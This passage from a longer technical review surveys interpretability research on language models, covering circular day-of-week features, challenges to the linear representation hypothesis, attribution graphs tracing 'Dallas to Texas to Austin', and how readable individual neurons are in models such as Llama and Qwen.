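| Day | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Monday | (1, 0) |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) |

All neighbouring days are now 0.87 apart, and moving to the next day is always a turn of about 51 degrees. No single direction in this plane gives the right order. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along the first axis. Tilting the direction slightly separates them, but the order becomes Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

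In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to find circles like this in language models. An SAE that learned only a few directions for a circle would need two of them at once to rebuild most points. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so the SAE tends to learn many directions spread around the circle, each close to its neighbours. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE features whose directions had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes. They found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, each in the right order, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

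A flat shape can also come from two separate concepts that happen to be in the same group. To check for this, Engels and colleagues tested whether some rotation would make the two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, and whether many of the points lie along one line, as they would if the group contained concepts that never occur together. A circle of days passes both tests for a real two-dimensional feature, because its first coordinate nearly determines the second and no line goes through more than two of the seven points. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable groups.

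They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Out of 49 prompts about days and 144 about months, Mistral 7B completed 31 and 125 correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so having them isn't enough to do this arithmetic.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activations at the word for the day to that day's point on a circle. They then moved the model's activation to another day's point and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all the questions. If the model uses the circle to identify the day in the question, moving Monday to Friday's point should change the answer to "two days from Monday" from Wednesday to Sunday. In early layers, this intervention shifted the model towards the new answer almost as much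 as replacing the layer's entire activation vector did. They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, and the results suggested that the model uses the angle to identify the day.

### Why a circle can still be linear

Olah thinks these circles are compatible with mathematical linearity. Each point on the circle defines a ray from zero, and moving outwards along the ray represents the same day more strongly, which meets the requirement that intensity be represented by scaling. The circle's plane can be nearly perpendicular to the directions of other concepts, so the model can combine a day with those concepts with little interference. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense.

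Although "day of the week" has no single direction, each day does, and a probe for one particular day still works. The dot product with Monday's direction, (1, 0), is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday.

One could then describe the circle as seven ordinary directions that happen to form a ring. Olah suggested that a single two-dimensional feature would be a more natural description if the points between the days also meant something, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late on" moved it towards the next.

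Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, concluded that the days are closer to seven separate states. They fitted a smooth curve through the activations for the days in Llama 3.1 8B and moved the layer 2 activation along it at a constant speed. The activations in later layers and the model's predictions hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days.

The early and late shifts that Engels and colleagues found appeared again, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. When the model continued sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day halfway to its neighbour on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate "late–early" direction changed it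 by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day almost entirely outside the plane of the circle.

Some of their other results fit Olah's two properties well. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation inwards along one day's ray, not around the circle towards the other day. This is expected if scaling represents intensity. In ordinary web text, the words before a day mostly shifted all seven days' points together, as expected if the model adds a vector for the context to a vector for the day.

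Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, so the result could be different for a continuous one such as colour.

### Steering along a curve

Some researchers now treat curved structures, or manifolds, as the units to study and steer with. In the coordinates above, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre of the circle and far from both Tuesday and Wednesday. Steering along this line passes through activations that the model may rarely produce.

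*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along straight lines with steering it along fitted curves. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words. The same happened with months, letters and people's ages. For ages, distances along the curve correlated at 0.999 with differences in the model's predictions, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances.

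These results show that steering along a curve can give better control than steering along a line, but not that every point on the curve has a meaning. Wurgaft and colleagues steered in layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 2 on the same kind of question, the answer changed in steps.

A model may also represent a concept on a circle but calculate without using the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than turning halfway around the circle of months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's internal sum from "6+8=" into questions about months, the model gave the matching month about as often as it normally answers such questions correctly. When they copied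 the sum from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem, the model often wrote the number, such as 14, and never a month.

They traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The same neurons add months, days, hours and plain numbers. They form groups, each of which writes to a different circle in the residual stream. The model does calculate with circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, fit decimal numbers rather than the 7 days of the week or the 12 months of the year.

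This doesn't contradict the experiments by Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle at the word for the day or month. That change affects what the later layers add, but it doesn't show how they add it.

### Who chases whom

Adding vectors also loses the role each concept plays in a sentence, even when the concepts have only two values. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (2, 1) and the vector for "dogs" is (1, 3). Their sum is (3, 4) whether the cats chase the dogs or the dogs chase the cats. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that a model has to combine each word with its role before adding. In the simplest version, the subject fills the first two places of a four-place vector and the object fills the last two. If we leave out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 1, 1, 3) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (1,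 3, 2, 1).

They fitted a more general version of this scheme to seven language models and found that it closely approximated the models' representations. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that the same kind of scheme captured over 60% of the variance in three language models' activations for simple sentences.

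The model still adds vectors, but "cats" has a different vector for each role, which the model builds systematically. McCoy and colleagues fitted their scheme without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject, and it still worked on sentences that did. This is evidence against the model learning each combination of word and role separately, as it would have to if "cats as subject" and "cats as object" were separate concepts. Keeping the original hypothesis that way would also require a million directions for 50,000 words in 20 roles.

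### One vector, four tasks

The most direct challenge to Olah's two properties comes from John Hewitt's *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Hewitt used gradient descent to train steering vectors for common language models. In one experiment, he scaled a single vector to four lengths, and at each length it steered the model for a different task and not for the other three. One of the tasks was to write responses with negative sentiment.

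This breaks intensity as scaling. If the direction stood for negative sentiment, a longer vector should make the response more negative, not switch to another task. It is easy to see how a nonlinear network could do this. If s is the length along a direction, three ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(s − 1) − 2 × ReLU(s − 2) + ReLU(s − 3)

This is 1 when s is 2, but 0 when s is 1, 3 or 4, so later layers could respond to a direction at one length but not at another.

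In the other experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered a model toward a different task. Their sum steered it toward an unrelated third task. This contradicts the idea that vectors compose by addition, which predicts that the sum would steer toward both original tasks.

One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to have these effects, so they may not be how the model itself represents anything. Suppose, for example, that concepts A, B and C have perpendicular directions, and a model acts on a concept only if its strength is above ½. The vector A − B + ½C makes the model act only on A, and B − A + ½C makes it act only on B. Their sum is C, which makes the model act only on C. Every concept in this model has one direction and the directions add normally, yet the model gives the same kind of result as Hewitt's second experiment.

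A mixture like this doesn't explain the first experiment as easily. Doubling the length of a vector doubles the strength of every concept in it, so something else, such as competition between the tasks, would have to switch off the earlier task.

Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call other steering vectors more natural. He argues that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better without making the text worse. On AxBench, a trained direction did steer much better than a difference of averages. Hewitt accepts that some definition of "natural" might exclude the counterexamples, but asks anyone who relies on one to state and defend it.

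Steering a model well with a vector doesn't show that the vector is the model's own representation. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many different vectors can have indistinguishable effects on a model's behaviour. For example, adding a component that later layers ignore changes the vector without changing the behaviour.

SAE features aren't an obvious standard either. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors from four methods into SAE features for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Incorrect feature labels could explain some of this, since the labels were often wrong in AxBench.

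Hewitt also cites a counterexample that doesn't depend on steering. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence, and the networks learned to store positions in nonlinear, onion-like layers. No one designed a vector to produce this, so the objection about naturalness doesn't apply. The result is good evidence against the strong claim, though it comes from networks quite unlike today's language models.

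None of this refutes the weak claim, and Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear, but it is hard to know which ones. A vector that works alone at one length may do something else when an engineer doubles it or adds a second vector, so it needs testing at the exact length and in the exact combination people will use.

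## Dallas, Texas, Austin: one answer traced through features and through neurons

Most of the experiments so far looked for one concept at a time, but a model usually has to combine several to answer a question. Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" seems to take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, Austin. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced these steps through learned features in one model. A year later, researchers at Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce traced them through MLP neurons in another. The Stanford and Transluce researchers also found that neurons had done badly in an earlier comparison largely because of which values it had treated as neurons.

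### Learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have computed "Texas" as an intermediate step, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

To find out, they used a cross-layer transcoder, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. Like other transcoders, it imitates a model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢₗ is the vector it writes at layer l, the imitation of that layer's MLP output is

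yₗ = the sum of fᵢdᵢₗ over every feature i that reads at layer l or earlier

The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

For a given prompt, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values they had when the model ran. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and feature s contributes

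fₛ × wₛₜ

to feature t, where wₛₜ measures how well what s writes matches what t reads. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 1.5, it contributes 3. The researchers work backwards from the answer and discard whatever has little influence on it. They call the result an attribution graph.

Lindsey and colleagues grouped the remaining features by hand, based on their roles in the graph and the texts that activated them. The "Dallas" group fed the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group fed a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital. Both routes led to "say Austin". The graph also had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas.

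They then tested the graph by changing features in the real model. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" and "say Austin" features became weaker, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. In the most convincing test, they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce that answer, so the model uses the intermediate step.

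The method has large gaps. In a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP with transcoder features, and the most likely next token stayed the same in only 50% of test cases. To trace a single prompt, they add "error nodes" that restore whatever the transcoder missed, but nobody can interpret these nodes. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

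Ameisen and colleagues also tried neurons, which did much worse than transcoder features. But they kept only neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold and set the others to zero, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. A neuron's activation is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 and adds 4 to the answer's score per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 3 and adds 0.1 per unit. A threshold of 1 removes the first neuron, which contributes 2 to the score, and keeps the second, which contributes only 0.3. Arora and colleagues point out that the obvious comparison, the same tracing method with neurons in place of features, was missing.

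### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit here is a small set of units and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. The units can be neurons or features. Arora and colleagues first compared the two kinds of unit on subject–verb agreement, using a benchmark from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and must prefer "have" over "has".

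Let m be the score the model gives the right verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. To test a circuit C, researchers run the model while holding every unit outside the circuit at its average activation over a dataset. They compare m(C), the result, with m(M) for the full model and m(∅) for a model with all units at their averages:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

They also do the reverse, holding the circuit's own units at their averages and leaving the rest alone:

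completeness = (m(everything except C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and 1 with all units set to their averages. If m is 4.6 for the circuit alone and 1.4 for everything except the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (1.4 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.1.

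Measuring faithfulness alone can miss backup neurons. If either of two groups of neurons can produce the right verb by itself, a circuit with only one group is perfectly faithful. But when researchers disable that circuit, the other group still produces the right verb, so completeness is 1.

Holding neurons at their average activation limits what a circuit has to contain. If every sentence in the dataset stops just before a verb, a neuron that makes the model write a verb is about equally active in all of them, so holding it at its average changes little. A small circuit for agreement therefore contains the neurons that distinguish singular from plural but not everything the model needs to finish the sentence.

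### Activations instead of outputs

The earlier results on this benchmark strongly favoured SAE features. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) recounts that in Pythia-70M, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. *Sparse Feature Circuits* also reports that crowdworkers found the features significantly easier to interpret than the neurons.

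According to Arora and colleagues, however, the "neurons" in such comparisons were the axes of the MLP's output, not the hidden neurons inside it. The output, which the layer adds to the residual stream, already mixes the contributions of all the hidden neurons.

Suppose a hidden neuron has activation 2 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one, and its output vector is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Switching from singular to plural changes one number among the activations but changes the output by (1, 1, 1, 1), so a circuit needs all four output axes to carry the difference in full. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 axes. If a neuron's output vector points in a random direction and a later layer reads along that direction, the largest 500 or so coordinates carry half of the effect, and the largest 1,800 or so carry 90%.

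An SAE trained on the output doesn't have this problem, because it can learn (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) as one of its directions. The earlier comparison thus allowed the SAE any direction but restricted "neurons" to the axes of the stream, which has no privileged basis. That comparison and the crowdworkers' ratings were fair tests of those axes, but they provide little evidence about hidden neurons.

Arora and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs of sentences to choose each circuit and 40 to test it. For similar scores, circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from outputs. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models. The highest-scoring output axes were mostly in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring hidden neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

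### RelP

SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than circuits of hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing how they chose the neurons.

The most direct way to measure a neuron's importance is to replace its activation with the one from a matching sentence, such as "The secretary near the cars", and see how much m changes. This takes a separate run for every neuron, and Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 of them. Researchers therefore usually estimate the effect from the gradient, which a single backward pass through the model gives for all neurons at once:

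score = change in activation × gradient of m with respect to that activation

Gradients can mislead in a deep network. Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. When x is −1.28, that number is 0.22 and the output is −0.28. But the curve is flat there, so the gradient is zero and whatever produced the −1.28 gets no credit for the output. Integrated Gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used 10 points, which took 10 backward passes.

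RelP (relevance patching) needs only one. It treats the multiplier as a constant when it works backwards, so it credits the input in this example with 0.22 × −1.28 = −0.28, the whole output. It also treats attention patterns and normalisation factors as constants. Llama computes each neuron's activation as a product of two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. For 3 × 4 = 12, the gradient would credit each factor with 12, or 24 in total, so RelP halves the credit for each.

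Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects of replacing activations. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 with RelP and 0.006 with the plain gradient method. But Arora and colleagues found that RelP did no better on average than a plain gradient method in the part of the MIB benchmark that treats whole attention heads and MLP layers as units.

With RelP, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as good as the SAE circuits. This is solid evidence because RelP only selects the neurons, and the test runs on the original model. The comparison also favored the SAEs, because their circuits could include an SAE's whole reconstruction error at one point in the model, a vector of thousands of numbers, as a single unit. The count of 200 treats the same neuron at two tokens as two units, so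 there may be fewer distinct neurons.

Neurons are only part of the mechanism, since MLP layers can't move information from the subject to the verb. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B with 18 neurons and one attention head. Some neurons strengthen the signal for singular or plural at the subject, and the head carries that signal to the position before the verb. Other neurons at that position promote the correct verb form, and a few seem to oppose it. The paper does not present this circuit as the complete mechanism.

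### The Dallas question in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues then gave the Dallas question to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. They kept every neuron whose RelP attribution was at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. After they excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every task and at many positions, 257 remained.

From the 257, they picked 23 neurons with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found: six neurons for "capital", six for "state", two for "Dallas", two for "Texas", four for "say a capital" and three for "say Austin".

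These names describe what the neurons do in this question, not everything they respond to. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". So a few neurons can produce the answer without Dallas or Austin having a neuron of its own. Groups of learned features can also include features that respond to other things. In a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, Ameisen and colleagues' group for him included a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

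Arora and colleagues call the match with the six earlier groups striking. It would be more striking if they had not known the groups in advance, because someone who searches 257 descriptions for neurons related to Texas or capitals will probably find some. The other 234 neurons remain unexplained.

The steering results are better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Steering each group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and in the expected way. When they suppressed "Texas", for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

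They also tested the most important "say a capital" neuron, number 8,079 in layer 23, on 50 questions of the same kind. In a majority of cases, scaling this one neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The factors ranged only from 0 to 2, so the neuron didn't need an extreme value. It seems to help determine whether the model takes the last step from the state to its capital. It can't be storing "Austin" itself, since scaling it works for many states.

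### Making sense of 257 neurons

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is an even bigger problem. Among the 1,000 most important neurons for subject–verb agreement, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

The automatic descriptions can also miss a neuron's role in a task. In the addition task, one neuron detected sums ending in 7 almost perfectly, but its description mentioned years ending in 7 in texts about US presidents or historical timelines. In the agreement circuit, another neuron's description was "words indicating qualities or categories", but the researchers read the texts that activated it and found plural nouns in several languages.

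A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automated the grouping. It measured which words in the prompt contributed to each neuron's activation and which answers the neuron promoted, then grouped neurons with similar results. A language model described each group, and another tried to predict the group's behaviour from the description. For eight groups from the capitals questions, the model's descriptions of what activates a group did about as well as people's (average correlation 0.77 against 0.78). Its descriptions of which answers a group promotes did better than people's (0.81 against 0.65).

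This removes much of the hand selection, but the researchers still choose the number of groups. The groups also overlap a lot, scoring 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1. The boundary between "Texas" and "Dallas" neurons may therefore be drawn partly for convenience.

Automation also lets researchers check whether the Dallas result is typical. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave 100 such questions to Gemma 2 2B, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. They traced the answers through transcoder features, and a language model grouped the features. The language model found a group for the right state or country in 97 cases, and suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely. The same procedure did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse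 to show the known steps.

A small circuit with good scores can still give the wrong explanation. A February 2026 forum post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, gives evidence of this in models trained to have few connections, and warns against judging circuits only by their size and task performance. The finding that neurons and SAE features tie on agreement rests largely on such measures. It shows that hidden neurons are no worse than SAE features as units for a small circuit, but it doesn't show that the model computes in those units.

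Arora and colleagues also studied a narrow range of tasks: agreement, capitals, addition, antonyms in several languages, and what a model infers about its user. In the agreement test, the model only chooses between two forms of a verb, so the 200 neurons it uses are a poor guide to how many it would need for a longer, more open-ended answer.

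## Qwen and Llama: reading the neurons of large language models

For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues picked 23 neurons that already had especially meaningful descriptions. This selection doesn't show what share of a large model's neurons have a clear description. In 2023, the best available estimates were below 2%. In 2026, several groups reported much higher figures, but they studied newer models and used different definitions of "clear".

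### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

The low figures come from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 MLP neurons in the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation alone to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The explanation's score depended on how well these predictions matched the real activations.

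OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 and the vast majority scored poorly. Cammarata, who had the original idea for the project, says about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the team's most generous measure.

A low score can mean that a neuron has no short explanation, or that it has one GPT-4 failed to find. GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's, and scores improved when GPT-4 looked for counterexamples and revised its first attempt. So the true share of readable neurons could be higher than 1.7%.

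It could also have been lower, because some high-scoring explanations were wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron was active on exactly the texts its explanation covered, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model used the concept. Even the top 0.6% of explanations had high error rates, and the tests found little or no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations implied.

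The project also looked only at what activates a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the same texts would activate it in either case.

### Gated neurons

Most recent language models, including Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, use gated neurons. A gated neuron has two sets of input weights, called the gate weights and the up weights, and takes the dot product of each with the residual stream. If the results are g and u, its activation is

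a = SiLU(g) × u

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so g determines whether the gate is open and u determines the sign:

| | u = 3 | u = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate open (g = 4) | 11.8 | −11.8 |
| Gate closed (g = −4) | −0.2 | 0.2 |

In GPT-2, a neuron's activation can't go below about −0.17, so only its positive activations can be strong. A gated neuron can also have strong negative activations, which add its output vector to the residual stream with its sign flipped.

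The two signs can respond to quite different inputs. When the gate is wide open, the activation is close to g × u, which one can rewrite as

g × u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

With g = 4 and u = 3, this is 12.25 − 0.25 = 12. With u = −3, it is 0.25 − 12.25 = −12. Strong positive activations therefore come almost entirely from the first term, which measures the residual stream along the sum of the two sets of weights. Strong negative activations come from the second term, which measures the residual stream along the difference between those weights. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that these two directions are roughly perpendicular, and they treat each neuron as two features, one per sign. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles.

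### Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

Counting poles instead of neurons makes a large difference. If 90% of poles have one job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would have two jobs, one for each sign. Counting the poles separately is reasonable, because the signs have different effects on the residual stream and later layers can respond to them differently. But fewer neurons represent a single concept than the 90% suggests.

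The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Cammarata says that including weak activations mostly adds related things like these. For strong activations, in smaller samples, about 97% of the neurons or poles were not arbitrary mixtures. This test is more lenient than requiring a single job, because a neuron with two related jobs passes it.

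Some apparent extra functions were errors by the tool that evaluated the activations. It used only the text before each token, so it couldn't account for the Titanic neuron often being active just before the word "boat". Correcting such errors is reasonable, but it can bias the result if researchers search harder for a connection when a neuron seems to have two functions than when it seems to have one.

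The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different tests, so the change between them doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become. In the 2023 test, GPT-4 had to find an explanation that predicts a neuron's activations. The 2026 estimate is based on whether the things that activate a pole belong together, with offshoots allowed. Nobody has applied both tests to both models. A group writing as inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check the 90% figure.

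### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and other colleagues of Cammarata's at Goodfire published more detailed measurements in November 2026, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Another expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

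They first asked how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, or average prediction error, by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of a typical correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%.

This is useful because a researcher who wants to explain a prediction can ignore most of the neurons with little loss. It doesn't show that the remaining neurons are readable, because a neuron that was strongly active on ten unrelated subjects, each rare, would pass the test just as well.

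How many neurons can be removed also depends on the model and on whether a correction is trained afterwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider about 50 activations per layer a good number to keep. When they only pruned the neurons of Gemma 3 4B, its predictions changed a lot, so they had to train a linear correction for what the remaining neurons added to the residual stream. With this correction, the remaining neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did.

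### Counting a neuron's modes

Tigges and colleagues studied how many functions a neuron has by tracing what activated it in different contexts and how later parts of the model used its output. They grouped cases with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron had a mode for Colorado and a rare second mode for tornadoes. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

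This definition of a job groups texts by the neuron's role in the computation, not by similarity of meaning. Two texts on the same subject can belong to different modes, and texts on unrelated subjects can belong to the same mode, depending on how the model uses the neuron in each. A neuron with one mode may therefore still look like a mixture to a person who sees only the texts that activate it.

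### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They tested the descriptions in three ways.

In the detection test, a language model read a description and judged whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test easy, because a description can be much too broad and still score well. If a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to "US states", the judge would rarely make a mistake, since few random passages mention any state. Testing it on passages about Utah and Wyoming would reveal the error.

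An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms if a neuron is rarely active. Suppose it is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the active passages and 5% of the inactive ones. The judge correctly flags 95 of the active passages but also flags about 5,000 inactive ones.

In the harder simulation test, a language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Removing the neuron worsens the predictions of the model that contains it. Replacing the neuron's activations with the simulated ones reversed 73% of the damage that the procedure could reverse at most. For example, if removing a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the procedure could reverse at most 8 of them, the simulation would reverse about 5.8.

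This test is more informative than detection because it weights each activation by its effect on the model. A description that was right about many unimportant cases but wrong about a few important ones would score badly. But the 73% excludes the weaker activations and anything beyond the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's total effect the description explains.

In the last test, an agent used its findings about a neuron to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised the known examples probably wouldn't have led to such text, so the test is good evidence that the agents had found what drives these neurons. However, it can't show whether something else activates them too.

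### Strong and weak activations

All three tests work best on a neuron's strongest activations. Tigges and colleagues defend focusing on these by reporting that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

An earlier result seems to contradict this. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that a neuron's highest activations account for only a very small percentage of its causal effect, and that the inputs behind its lower activations are often very different from those behind its highest. They concluded that a weighted combination of concepts describes a neuron better than a single concept does.

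Both findings can be true of the same neuron, depending on which activations count as "high". Suppose that a neuron's effect is proportional to its activation, and that out of 1,000 tokens, its activation is 10 on one, 3 on another 29 and zero on the rest. The activations total 10 + 87 = 97, so the strongest contributes about 10% of the neuron's effect, while the top 3% of tokens contribute all of it. A researcher who reads only the top example would therefore miss most of what the neuron does.

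Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how much the activation range matters in one layer of Gemma 3 4B by testing how well texts that activate one unit can be told apart from texts that activate others. When they used only the strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When they sampled texts from the whole range, the neurons' scores fell noticeably relative to the features'. A neuron's broader activations formed several internally coherent groups.

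*DUNE* (2026), a paper on a method for splitting neurons into parts with fewer meanings, gives examples from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. Three neurons each respond to kinds of text with no obvious connection. One responds to code for styling web pages and to conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third neuron still got 0.93 on an automatic readability score, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. These neurons were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how common such mixtures are, and larger models may have fewer.

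The choice of texts also matters. BERT's neuron 221 seemed to stand for something different in each dataset, and a neuron with one mode in ordinary text could have others elsewhere. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, lists texts that would make a harder test: patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, unusual tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. People often want interpretability for such unfamiliar cases. The post also suggests judging an explanation by whether it predicts a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

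### The "John" neuron

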